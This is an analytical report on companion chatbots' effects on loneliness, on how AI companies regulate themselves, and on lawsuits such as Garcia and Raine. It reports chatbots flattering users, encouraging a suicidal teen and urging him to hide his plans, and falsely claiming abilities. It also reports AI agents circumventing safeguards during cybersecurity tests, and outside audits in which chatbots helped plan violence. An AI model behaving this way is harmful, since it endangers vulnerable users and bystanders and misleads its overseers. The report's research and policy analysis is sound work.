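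Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They added a pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, in five steps from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder at parting from the chatbot, and this gap grew over the month.

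So people became more attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health, though this doesn't show that it harmed them. The trial also confirms a weakness in training on users' ratings, because first impressions overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot a month later.

The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked a randomly chosen half of its 12,365 French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. They still found the conversations pleasant, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The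 trial was big enough to detect very small effects, so its results may be reliable without being large. People who choose to confide in a chatbot on a bad evening might also respond differently from people asked to do so every day.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. At a follow-up two weeks later, the difference was 0.16 SD. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change.

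Some of this may come from the experiment itself, because participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a point of seeing friends. Dropout could also skew the comparison, since 26% of those assigned to one day left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

If the effect is real, the likely cause is that people use chatbots for everyday tasks that would otherwise involve talking to someone. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have used AI. Even a candid chatbot that never flatters users or tries to stop them from leaving could displace such conversations. Rules against manipulative design would not prevent this kind of loneliness, and few people would want to ban such ordinary uses.

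### Surveys and the direction of cause

Trials rarely last more than a month, so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from surveys. Gallup's 2026 survey of young people in 16 countries found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend. A single survey can't show whether chatbots made them lonely or whether they turned to chatbots because they were already lonely.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over 12 months (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and people who used them more tended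 to feel more isolated four months after that. The link from chatbot use to later isolation rests on a single survey question. With a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found that disconnected people turned to chatbots, but not that chatbots left people less connected.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. The links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and early use had no direct link to later well-being. The study measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so the data would look much the same if people had first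 become unhappy, then stopped seeing friends and finally turned to a chatbot.

Researchers at Aalto University studied Replika users' Reddit posts. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that these posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during grief or after a breakup. This kind of comparison can adjust for differences that appear in people's posts, but not for a bereavement they never wrote about.

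### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which shares its lead author with the study of manipulative goodbyes. It found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People expected less relief than they got. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, a friendly, empathetic chatbot had the largest effect in these 15-minute conversations, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a useless one had none. A rule that made every chatbot cold could therefore reduce this benefit.

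In another study, people talked to the companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. This shows repeated short-term relief, which is worth having, but not a lasting reduction in loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, describes the relief as temporary and stronger for lonelier people.

In a Canadian trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but their loneliness did not fall any further. Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness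 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The researchers stress that they found no sign of harm, and that companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends. A New York pilot programme gives this idea some support, as nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, Osmonbekov writes. Without a comparison group, however, the decline could have other causes.

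Someone who can see a therapist next week may lose something by confiding in a chatbot instead, but for someone who faces a six-month wait or would never tell a doctor, the alternative may be nobody. The students' better mood shows that even a short conversation can ease distress, and a chatbot is available at any hour. None of these trials tested a chatbot on people who needed treatment and could not get it, so the benefit to them is plausible, but these trials don't establish it. A regulator that restricts emotional conversations should count this possible loss along with the harm it hopes to prevent.

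### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the studies are set side by side.

| Study | Participants and length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 15-minute chats, in one study daily for a week | Other activities, including talking to a person | Fell after each chat |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | A daily journal or texting a peer | No better than the journal |
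| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference in the revised version |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, four weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell by 0.10 SD during the break |

Length of use is one likely reason the findings differ. One chat can cheer someone up, but chatting every night can replace the phone calls that would have kept a friendship going. The choice of comparison also matters, because talking to a chatbot may relieve loneliness more than watching a video but less than talking to a fellow student. A company or its critics can choose whichever comparison suits them.

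Products differ too, as Flourish and PolyBuzz do, so findings about ChatGPT may not apply to an app that sells romance. Users also differ. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to be lonely after four weeks of using ChatGPT, though they call this finding exploratory. Attractive products are also not always habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks later.

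### Rare and severe harm

The delusions and suicides reported in families' lawsuits against chatbot companies are much more serious than a small shift on a loneliness scale. A detailed case that includes the full conversation can show that a chatbot encouraged a person in crisis, but not how often this happens or whether the crisis would have happened anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will have a breakdown in any given week regardless of what a chatbot tells them.

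Trials cannot settle the question either, because they are too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true risk were 3 in 1,000 per person, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so the trial rules out only risks above roughly that level with 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, a risk just below that limit would mean almost 300,000 people seriously harmed. Researchers also protect their participants, which makes a severe outcome less likely in a trial than in ordinary life.

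To estimate how often chatbots harm people, researchers would need to know how many users show signs of a crisis, what the chatbot told them, and how often similar people who don't use it have the same kind of crisis. The companies hold most of the data on the first two.

### Which claims are well supported

The evidence that flattery raises approval is strong. Cheng and colleagues found this effect in imagined and real disputes, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that it lasted through three weeks of use. OpenAI also saw signs of it in user trials before its April 2025 update. The preference isn't universal, since 45% of people who had tried all three chatbots in one comparison chose a less flattering one.

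There is also good evidence that flattery alters judgement, at least briefly. People who are told they were right become more certain of it and less willing to apologise. How much of this effect is attributed to flattery depends on whether flattery is compared with a neutral response or a critical one. Researchers don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it persists after people talk to a friend.

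Existing studies do not establish that engaging chatbots cause lasting harm at scale. The French trial is the best reason to take the claim seriously, because it randomly assigned daily personal conversations and found adverse effects on several measures. But it lasted four weeks, and the year-long studies cannot separate cause from effect. The lack of evidence about lasting harm does not prove that these chatbots are safe. If OpenAI ran one of its A/B tests for six months and asked both groups about their friendships and mood, it could learn more about lasting effects than any outside team has been able to.

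## Why not rely on the companies' own safeguards?

A company that ran a six-month trial on its own users could also act on the results, with no regulator involved. Evidence that some chatbots harm people is therefore only half of the case for an outside check. The other half has to explain why companies would do too little if left alone, and it usually rests on five premises:

1. Users can't tell how safe a chatbot is before they rely on it.
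2. The company holds most of the data that would show how safe it is.
3. Part of the harm falls on people who never chose the product.
4. A company can gain on its rivals by spending less on safety.
5. A company can revise its own promises.

If all five premises hold, even a well-meaning company may provide less safety than its users would want, and outsiders won't know how much less. Some of the premises have better support than others.

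### What users can see

Anyone can judge a chatbot's writing within minutes, but most people never trigger its crisis safeguards, and those who do learn whether they work only when they need them. Asking the chatbot doesn't help. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied one user's conversations with ChatGPT and found its claims about an ability it lacked so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether they were true. OpenAI confirmed that they were false, but an ordinary user may not know whom to ask.

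Users notice faults that appear in everyday conversation, as they did within two days of the flattering GPT-4o update. Outside testers can look for rarer faults, but their results are hard for a parent to use. In March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test in which accounts posing as 13-year-olds asked for help planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped, and Meta AI did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. That May and June, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested whether sustained conversations could draw several kinds of harmful content out of four chatbots. Meta AI failed in only 5% of attempts, because a filter blocked most requests before the model could respond. Meta may have strengthened the filter between the two tests, or the filter may catch some kinds of requests better than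 others.

Companies can also make outside testing harder. According to Ticong in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and Character.AI prohibits users from misrepresenting who they are. Meta's contractors therefore risked breaking these rules when they secretly tested rivals' protections for teenagers.

### What the companies know

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) disclosed some of this data, which the public rarely sees. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, these shares are about 560,000 people for psychosis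 or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

The figures count people who seem to be in distress. They don't show that ChatGPT caused it, and they could be far wrong, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare condition. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will report 0.07%, when the true figure is 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If the detector instead misses half of the real cases and has no false alarms, the same 0.07% means 1.1 million people. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, but its announcement doesn't include either error rate, and an outsider would need the conversations to calculate them.

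A company can also hold data without looking at it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, while some users were becoming delusional, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. So the second premise holds, but better access would not have given outsiders a count of users in distress, because nobody had made one.

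In the October announcement, OpenAI also reported that unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations had become 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI itself defined a satisfactory reply and measured how often its model gave one. It did not publish the starting rate in real use, so a 65% fall could be from 10 bad replies in 100 to 3.5, or from 40 to 14.

The results also depend on the test a company chooses. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October, it scored that August model at 27% on a new set of difficult mental health conversations, and the updated model at 92%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither score describes ordinary use. Clinicians who worked with the company found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one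 another only 71% to 77% of the time. The updated model is probably better, but the size of the measured improvement depends heavily on how OpenAI chose to test it.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

If a chatbot harms only its users, better information might be enough, since an informed customer can leave. Information does much less to protect bystanders, such as the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot, who never agreed to its terms of service. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had circumvented safeguards during cybersecurity testing and accessed outside computer systems (MLex, 2026). The owners of those systems had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

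Companies do consider people other than their users to some extent. OpenAI has staff who review conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt someone, and it may report an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, it did not report self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Both policies are defensible, but each involves weighing a user's privacy against someone's life, and OpenAI alone decides how to do that.

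This premise is weaker for companion chatbots, because most of the direct harm falls on the user. Some falls on other people, such as the user's family or a friend who never gets an apology because the chatbot told the user they were right.

### A two-company example

In this invented example, two companies sell similar chatbots, and each earns $100 million a year while both have strong safeguards. If either company weakens its safeguards, it saves $20 million and takes $20 million of business from its rival, because users like the looser chatbot and can't see the risk. But the scandals that follow put people off chatbots in general, which costs each company $20 million. The first company ends up $20 million better off, and its rival ends up $40 million worse off.

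| Profit in $ million (A, B) | B keeps strong safeguards | B weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strong safeguards | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| A weakens them | 120, 60 | 80, 80 |

Both companies would rather both have strong safeguards than both have weak ones, and each would adopt strong safeguards if that guaranteed the other would too. Without a guarantee, A earns $20 million more by weakening its safeguards whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both weaken their safeguards, and they end up with $80 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both companies care about safety.

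Anything that costs a company more than $20 million for weakening its safeguards will change its choice. Here are three possibilities:

- A binding rule carries a fine of $100 million, and inspectors catch one violation in four.
- Reputation matters because there is a 50% chance that customers learn which chatbot is less safe. If they do, the weaker company loses $40 million of business to a safer rival instead of gaining $20 million.
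- Liability makes the company pay for half of the harm it causes. Weak safeguards cause $60 million of harm to users and others.

| A's expected profit in $ million | B strong: A stays strong | B strong: A weakens | B weak: A stays strong | B weak: A weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| Binding rule | 100 | 95 | 60 | 55 |
| Reputation | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Liability | 100 | 90 | 60 | 50 |

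In all three cases, A does better with strong safeguards, whatever B does. But each remedy can fail. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the expected fine falls to $10 million and weakening safeguards becomes profitable again. Reputation fails to deter a company if customers have less than a one-in-three chance of finding out, and liability fails if the company expects to pay for less than a third of the harm. An auditor who makes violations easier to discover can therefore strengthen all three remedies, even without the power to punish.

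The companies might also keep their safeguards in place without a regulator. If both expect to compete for many years, A can threaten to weaken its safeguards as soon as B does. B would then gain $20 million in the first year after weakening its own and lose $20 million in every later year. This only works if each company can see the other's safeguards, which is why published safety policies can help even when nobody enforces them.

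Real companies don't all behave as the example predicts. Steel and colleagues found a fortyfold difference between the four chatbots they tested. Gemini gave way about two times in three, while Claude refused almost every time. This gap would not exist if competition always pushed safeguards down to the same level. Some customers, especially businesses, may pay more for a product with stronger safeguards. A company selling to them would then lose money by weakening its safeguards, rather than gain the $20 million in the example. The fourth premise is true of some safeguards and some markets, and it is most plausible where a safeguard makes the product less enjoyable.

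### Promises that companies have changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and has little bearing on lonely users, but it was one of the most demanding promises an AI company had made. According to Semafor, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

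Anthropic (2026) also cited ambiguity in its thresholds, slow government action, and the possibility that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its roadmap sets public goals, which the company describes as nonbinding. Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than keeping the old promise in name by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still regard this as a broken commitment, and that some now put no trust in any AI company's safety promises.

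OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The same update removed the risk of AI persuading people on a mass scale from the framework and left it to other company policies.

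Legislatures change laws too, but a company can't change a law on its own when a competitor pulls ahead. The fifth premise therefore has strong support. The reasons both companies gave closely match the bottom-left and top-right corners of the example, where the one careful company is worse off because of its rival's choice.

### How the safeguards have performed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might first point to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up*, Nolan (2025)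 quotes Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, comparing this to a carmaker that won't guarantee its seat belts beyond 20 kilometres.

The weakness is serious because people who come to depend on a chatbot are likely to have long conversations with it. OpenAI reported in October that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In 2026 it reported a further improvement of 39% in suicide and self-harm cases after giving its default model summaries of earlier warning signs. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. They suggest that the company has worked steadily on the problem, but also that the October models still needed a lot of improvement.

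At Meta, by contrast, the written rules themselves were at fault, so testing whether its chatbots followed them would have missed the problem. An internal document of more than 200 pages allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new rules.

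In 2026, several teams compared the safeguards companies described with how their products behaved. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to professional help, and in the United States to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts and put 16 variations of each to ChatGPT's health service. A banner linking to 988 appeared in four of the 14 cases. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, and never when the message also included normal test results. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for those who had.

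Even without the banner, the written replies to that patient still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers also made the chatbot choose from four levels of urgency, which a real user wouldn't do. Even so, they found a safeguard that switched off for reasons no user could guess. OpenAI could have run the same test before launch, and may have, but users have no way to know.

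The protections that companies add to their own apps do seem to make a large difference. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five companies' models, 100 times each, through the ordinary apps and through the direct connection that other businesses use to build products. The models gave a direct answer to the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the direct connection.

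But an operator that builds a companion on the same model doesn't automatically get those protections. The researchers tested the direct connection without any instructions from an operator, so a finished product would probably fall in between. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 pilot study, found that commercial AI mental health apps scored an average of 24.9 out of 65 for crisis support, and rated none of them good. A customer of another company may therefore learn very little from a developer's statement about its own chatbot.

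### The case for self-regulation

Companies have some advantages over regulators. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, when an ordinary regulator might not yet have requested documents. Its research with MIT relied on access to users that outsiders don't have. More than 170 clinicians worked on its October 2025 improvements, and few public agencies could recruit that many at short notice.

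Self-interest can also favour safety. A scandal embarrasses a company in front of its customers, investors and staff, and skilled engineers can easily leave for another job. Employees also often care about safety for its own sake, and they can push for it from inside. After Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, employees offered to help, and some described the experiences of relatives and friends.

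Voluntary rules can also spread and improve. Anthropic says its 2023 policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers later drew on the approach. The policy's problems also support self-regulation. Anthropic found its original thresholds too ambiguous to apply with confidence and could rewrite them, whereas a law might have forced every company to follow the same thresholds for years.

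This is a good case for letting companies design and run most of their own safeguards, but a less convincing one for letting them be the only judges of those safeguards. Customers punish companies for what they notice, and many ChatGPT users noticed and complained that GPT-5, though safer, was colder. A problem also has to become public before it can hurt a company's reputation. JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective at addressing harm, although chatbot companies have done more in some areas than that comparison suggests.

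The companies don't all defend self-regulation, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit law and the two California laws on auditors. A company in the two-company example should support such laws if it would keep strong safeguards as long as its rival had to do the same. Large companies may also support regulation out of self-interest when small rivals would struggle to afford compliance.

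### Which improvements came first

The order of events gives some idea of what companies do unprompted.

| When | Improvement | Outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI trains its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively | The Raine lawsuit was more than two years away |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy on catastrophic risks, and rivals follow | The White House had obtained voluntary commitments in July |
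| May 2025 | Anthropic activates stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | California's SB 53 was still four months away |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders and releases the less flattering GPT-5 | Users had complained about flattery, and reports of users in crisis had appeared |
| August 2025 | Meta removes its rules allowing romantic chats with children | Reuters had asked about them |
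| September and October 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls and updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress | The Raine family had sued, and 44 attorneys general had warned chatbot makers |

A safeguard can follow pressure without being caused by it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, which announced the parental controls a week after the company acknowledged its long-conversation problem, said that the work was already under way. Software takes time to build, so this may well be true, though the lawsuit could still have made the work a higher priority.

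OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea for break reminders from their study with MIT, which appeared in March 2025. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI didn't take up the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The colleagues' criticism of the study was reasonable, but a reminder is easy to add and a user can ignore it, so OpenAI could have tried one without waiting for better evidence.

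The early improvements mostly dealt with dangerous answers, such as instructions for self-harm or help with a weapon. Companies were slower to address the risks of long conversations, flattery and attachment, where safeguards may make people use the product less. Common Sense Media noticed a related pattern when it tested four leading chatbots on teenagers' accounts in 2025. It credited the companies with improvements in suicide prevention, which had drawn most of the publicity, but found that the chatbots failed to handle anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis and other conditions properly. Meta replied that the test predated important updates.

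Companies made all the improvements in the table without a law that specifically required them. Pressure from reporters, families and state officials was enough to prompt some of these changes, but these groups could only press companies about failures they had heard of. Meta changed its rules for children because Reuters had seen an internal document.

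## Are lawsuits and consumer-protection agencies enough?

Families and state officials who learn of a failure can also sue the company and demand internal documents that a reporter could see only through a leak. They don't need a special AI law to do this. Most suits against chatbot companies rely on product liability, negligence and bans on deceptive business practices, all of which long predate chatbots.

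### What a claimant must prove

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products. Most US states recognise strict product liability, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), a lawyer's presentation. Under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, but it covers services as well as products.

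| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where chatbots strain the test |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | A court may decide that a chatbot isn't a product, or that the harm came from its words |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning, and one would have prevented the injury | Users may ignore warnings, and parents may never see them |
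| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm | The law does not ordinarily make one party responsible for another's suicide |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled people and, in a private suit, this caused an actual loss | Users may know that they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway |

Every private claim in the table requires causation, and the claimant normally has to show that it is more likely than not. That is hard when the injury has other possible causes. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 vulnerable people would have a serious crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 15 would have one with it. For each of the 15, there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot made the difference. On these figures alone, none of them could win, and the company would pay nothing for the five crises it caused. If the number with a chatbot were 25 instead,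 the chance would be 60% and all 25 could win, including the ten who would have had a crisis anyway.

Besides statistics, claimants may have a transcript of what a chatbot told someone minutes before a death. That may persuade a jury even when the average risk is low, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Smaller harms will seldom reach a jury. In one experiment, three weeks with a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but no individual could prove such a loss, and few lawyers would take the case.

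### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was the first ruling on how these tests apply to companion chatbots. It came in Megan Garcia's suit against the company behind Character.AI. Garcia alleged that her son Sewell started using the app in April 2023, at 14, when it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with a character he loved, and died by suicide.

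In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed all but one of Garcia's claims against the company to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app harmed Sewell. Garcia also sued Google, whose staff had warned about the risks of an earlier chatbot that Character.AI's founders built there. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway couldn't yet consider evidence of anything Google had since done to correct the problems.

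Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and for that reason one had rejected a claim that a video game inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver said the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages or its characters' programmed human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats.

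In an interview with TechRadar, *'Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool'*, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes this as a ruling that AI companions are products. The order is narrower than that, and its distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to flattery. Flattery can result from a training choice, such as how much weight to give thumbs-up ratings, but users read it as text, so a claimant will call it a design defect and the company will call it expression. Courts also disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge there let product claims over particular platform features proceed.

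On negligence, Conway accepted that the company did not have custody of Sewell, which normally makes a hospital responsible for preventing a patient's suicide. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. On failure to warn, it was enough at this stage for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the danger. The deception claim concerned characters that insisted they were real people.

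Garcia also claimed unjust enrichment, a doctrine that can make a company give up gains it would be unfair to keep. She alleged that the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data. Conway let this claim proceed, and it was the one most directly about the business model. Conway also accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if it had supplied technology to the app and helped to integrate it. So a developer can't assume that only the operator will be liable for a companion built on its model.

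### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including court-ordered damages. Courthouse News reports that the company's lawyer cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". Judge Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

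Conway drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that a person who writes an algorithm to remove certain opinions from a website is expressing a choice, but that the same might not be true of an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. On this view, the more a company trains a chatbot to please each user, the harder it is to say whose message the chatbot expresses.

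AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the court was wrong to leave open whether words in a conversation are speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the analysis cursory in its account of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The objection has force because a user's interest in reading a reply doesn't obviously depend on whether a person wrote it. But protecting the replies as speech wouldn't necessarily protect a company's failure to check users' ages.

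The company asked for an immediate appeal. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights groups, supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but Conway refused it in July 2025. The parties then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question in this case.

Platform immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post. The defence is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot composes its own replies, but lawyers still expect companies to try it. In May 2026 the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. According to Rinkerman, the family explain in advance in their complaint why Section 230 should not apply.

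### How the Garcia case ended

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

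Garcia settled about 15 months after she sued, which spared her a trial that she might have lost on causation. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and other parents can't learn from the settlement what the company knew. A family can reasonably prefer to settle even if the public would have learned more from a trial.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after the death of their son Adam. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his plans when he wanted his family to notice them. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They want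 damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

The design defects the Raines allege are ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, increased sycophancy, constant encouragement to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. They allege that OpenAI built these features to create dependence, and that it cut short safety testing to release GPT-4o ahead of competitors. Some of the features also make ChatGPT useful, since a student, for example, may want it to remember last week's lesson. Under one test that California courts use, a jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits.

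Claimants can strengthen a design case by pointing to a safer alternative. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. Blocking might have stopped the dangerous replies, but abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could also be harmful. A jury would probably need experts to explain which approach is safer.

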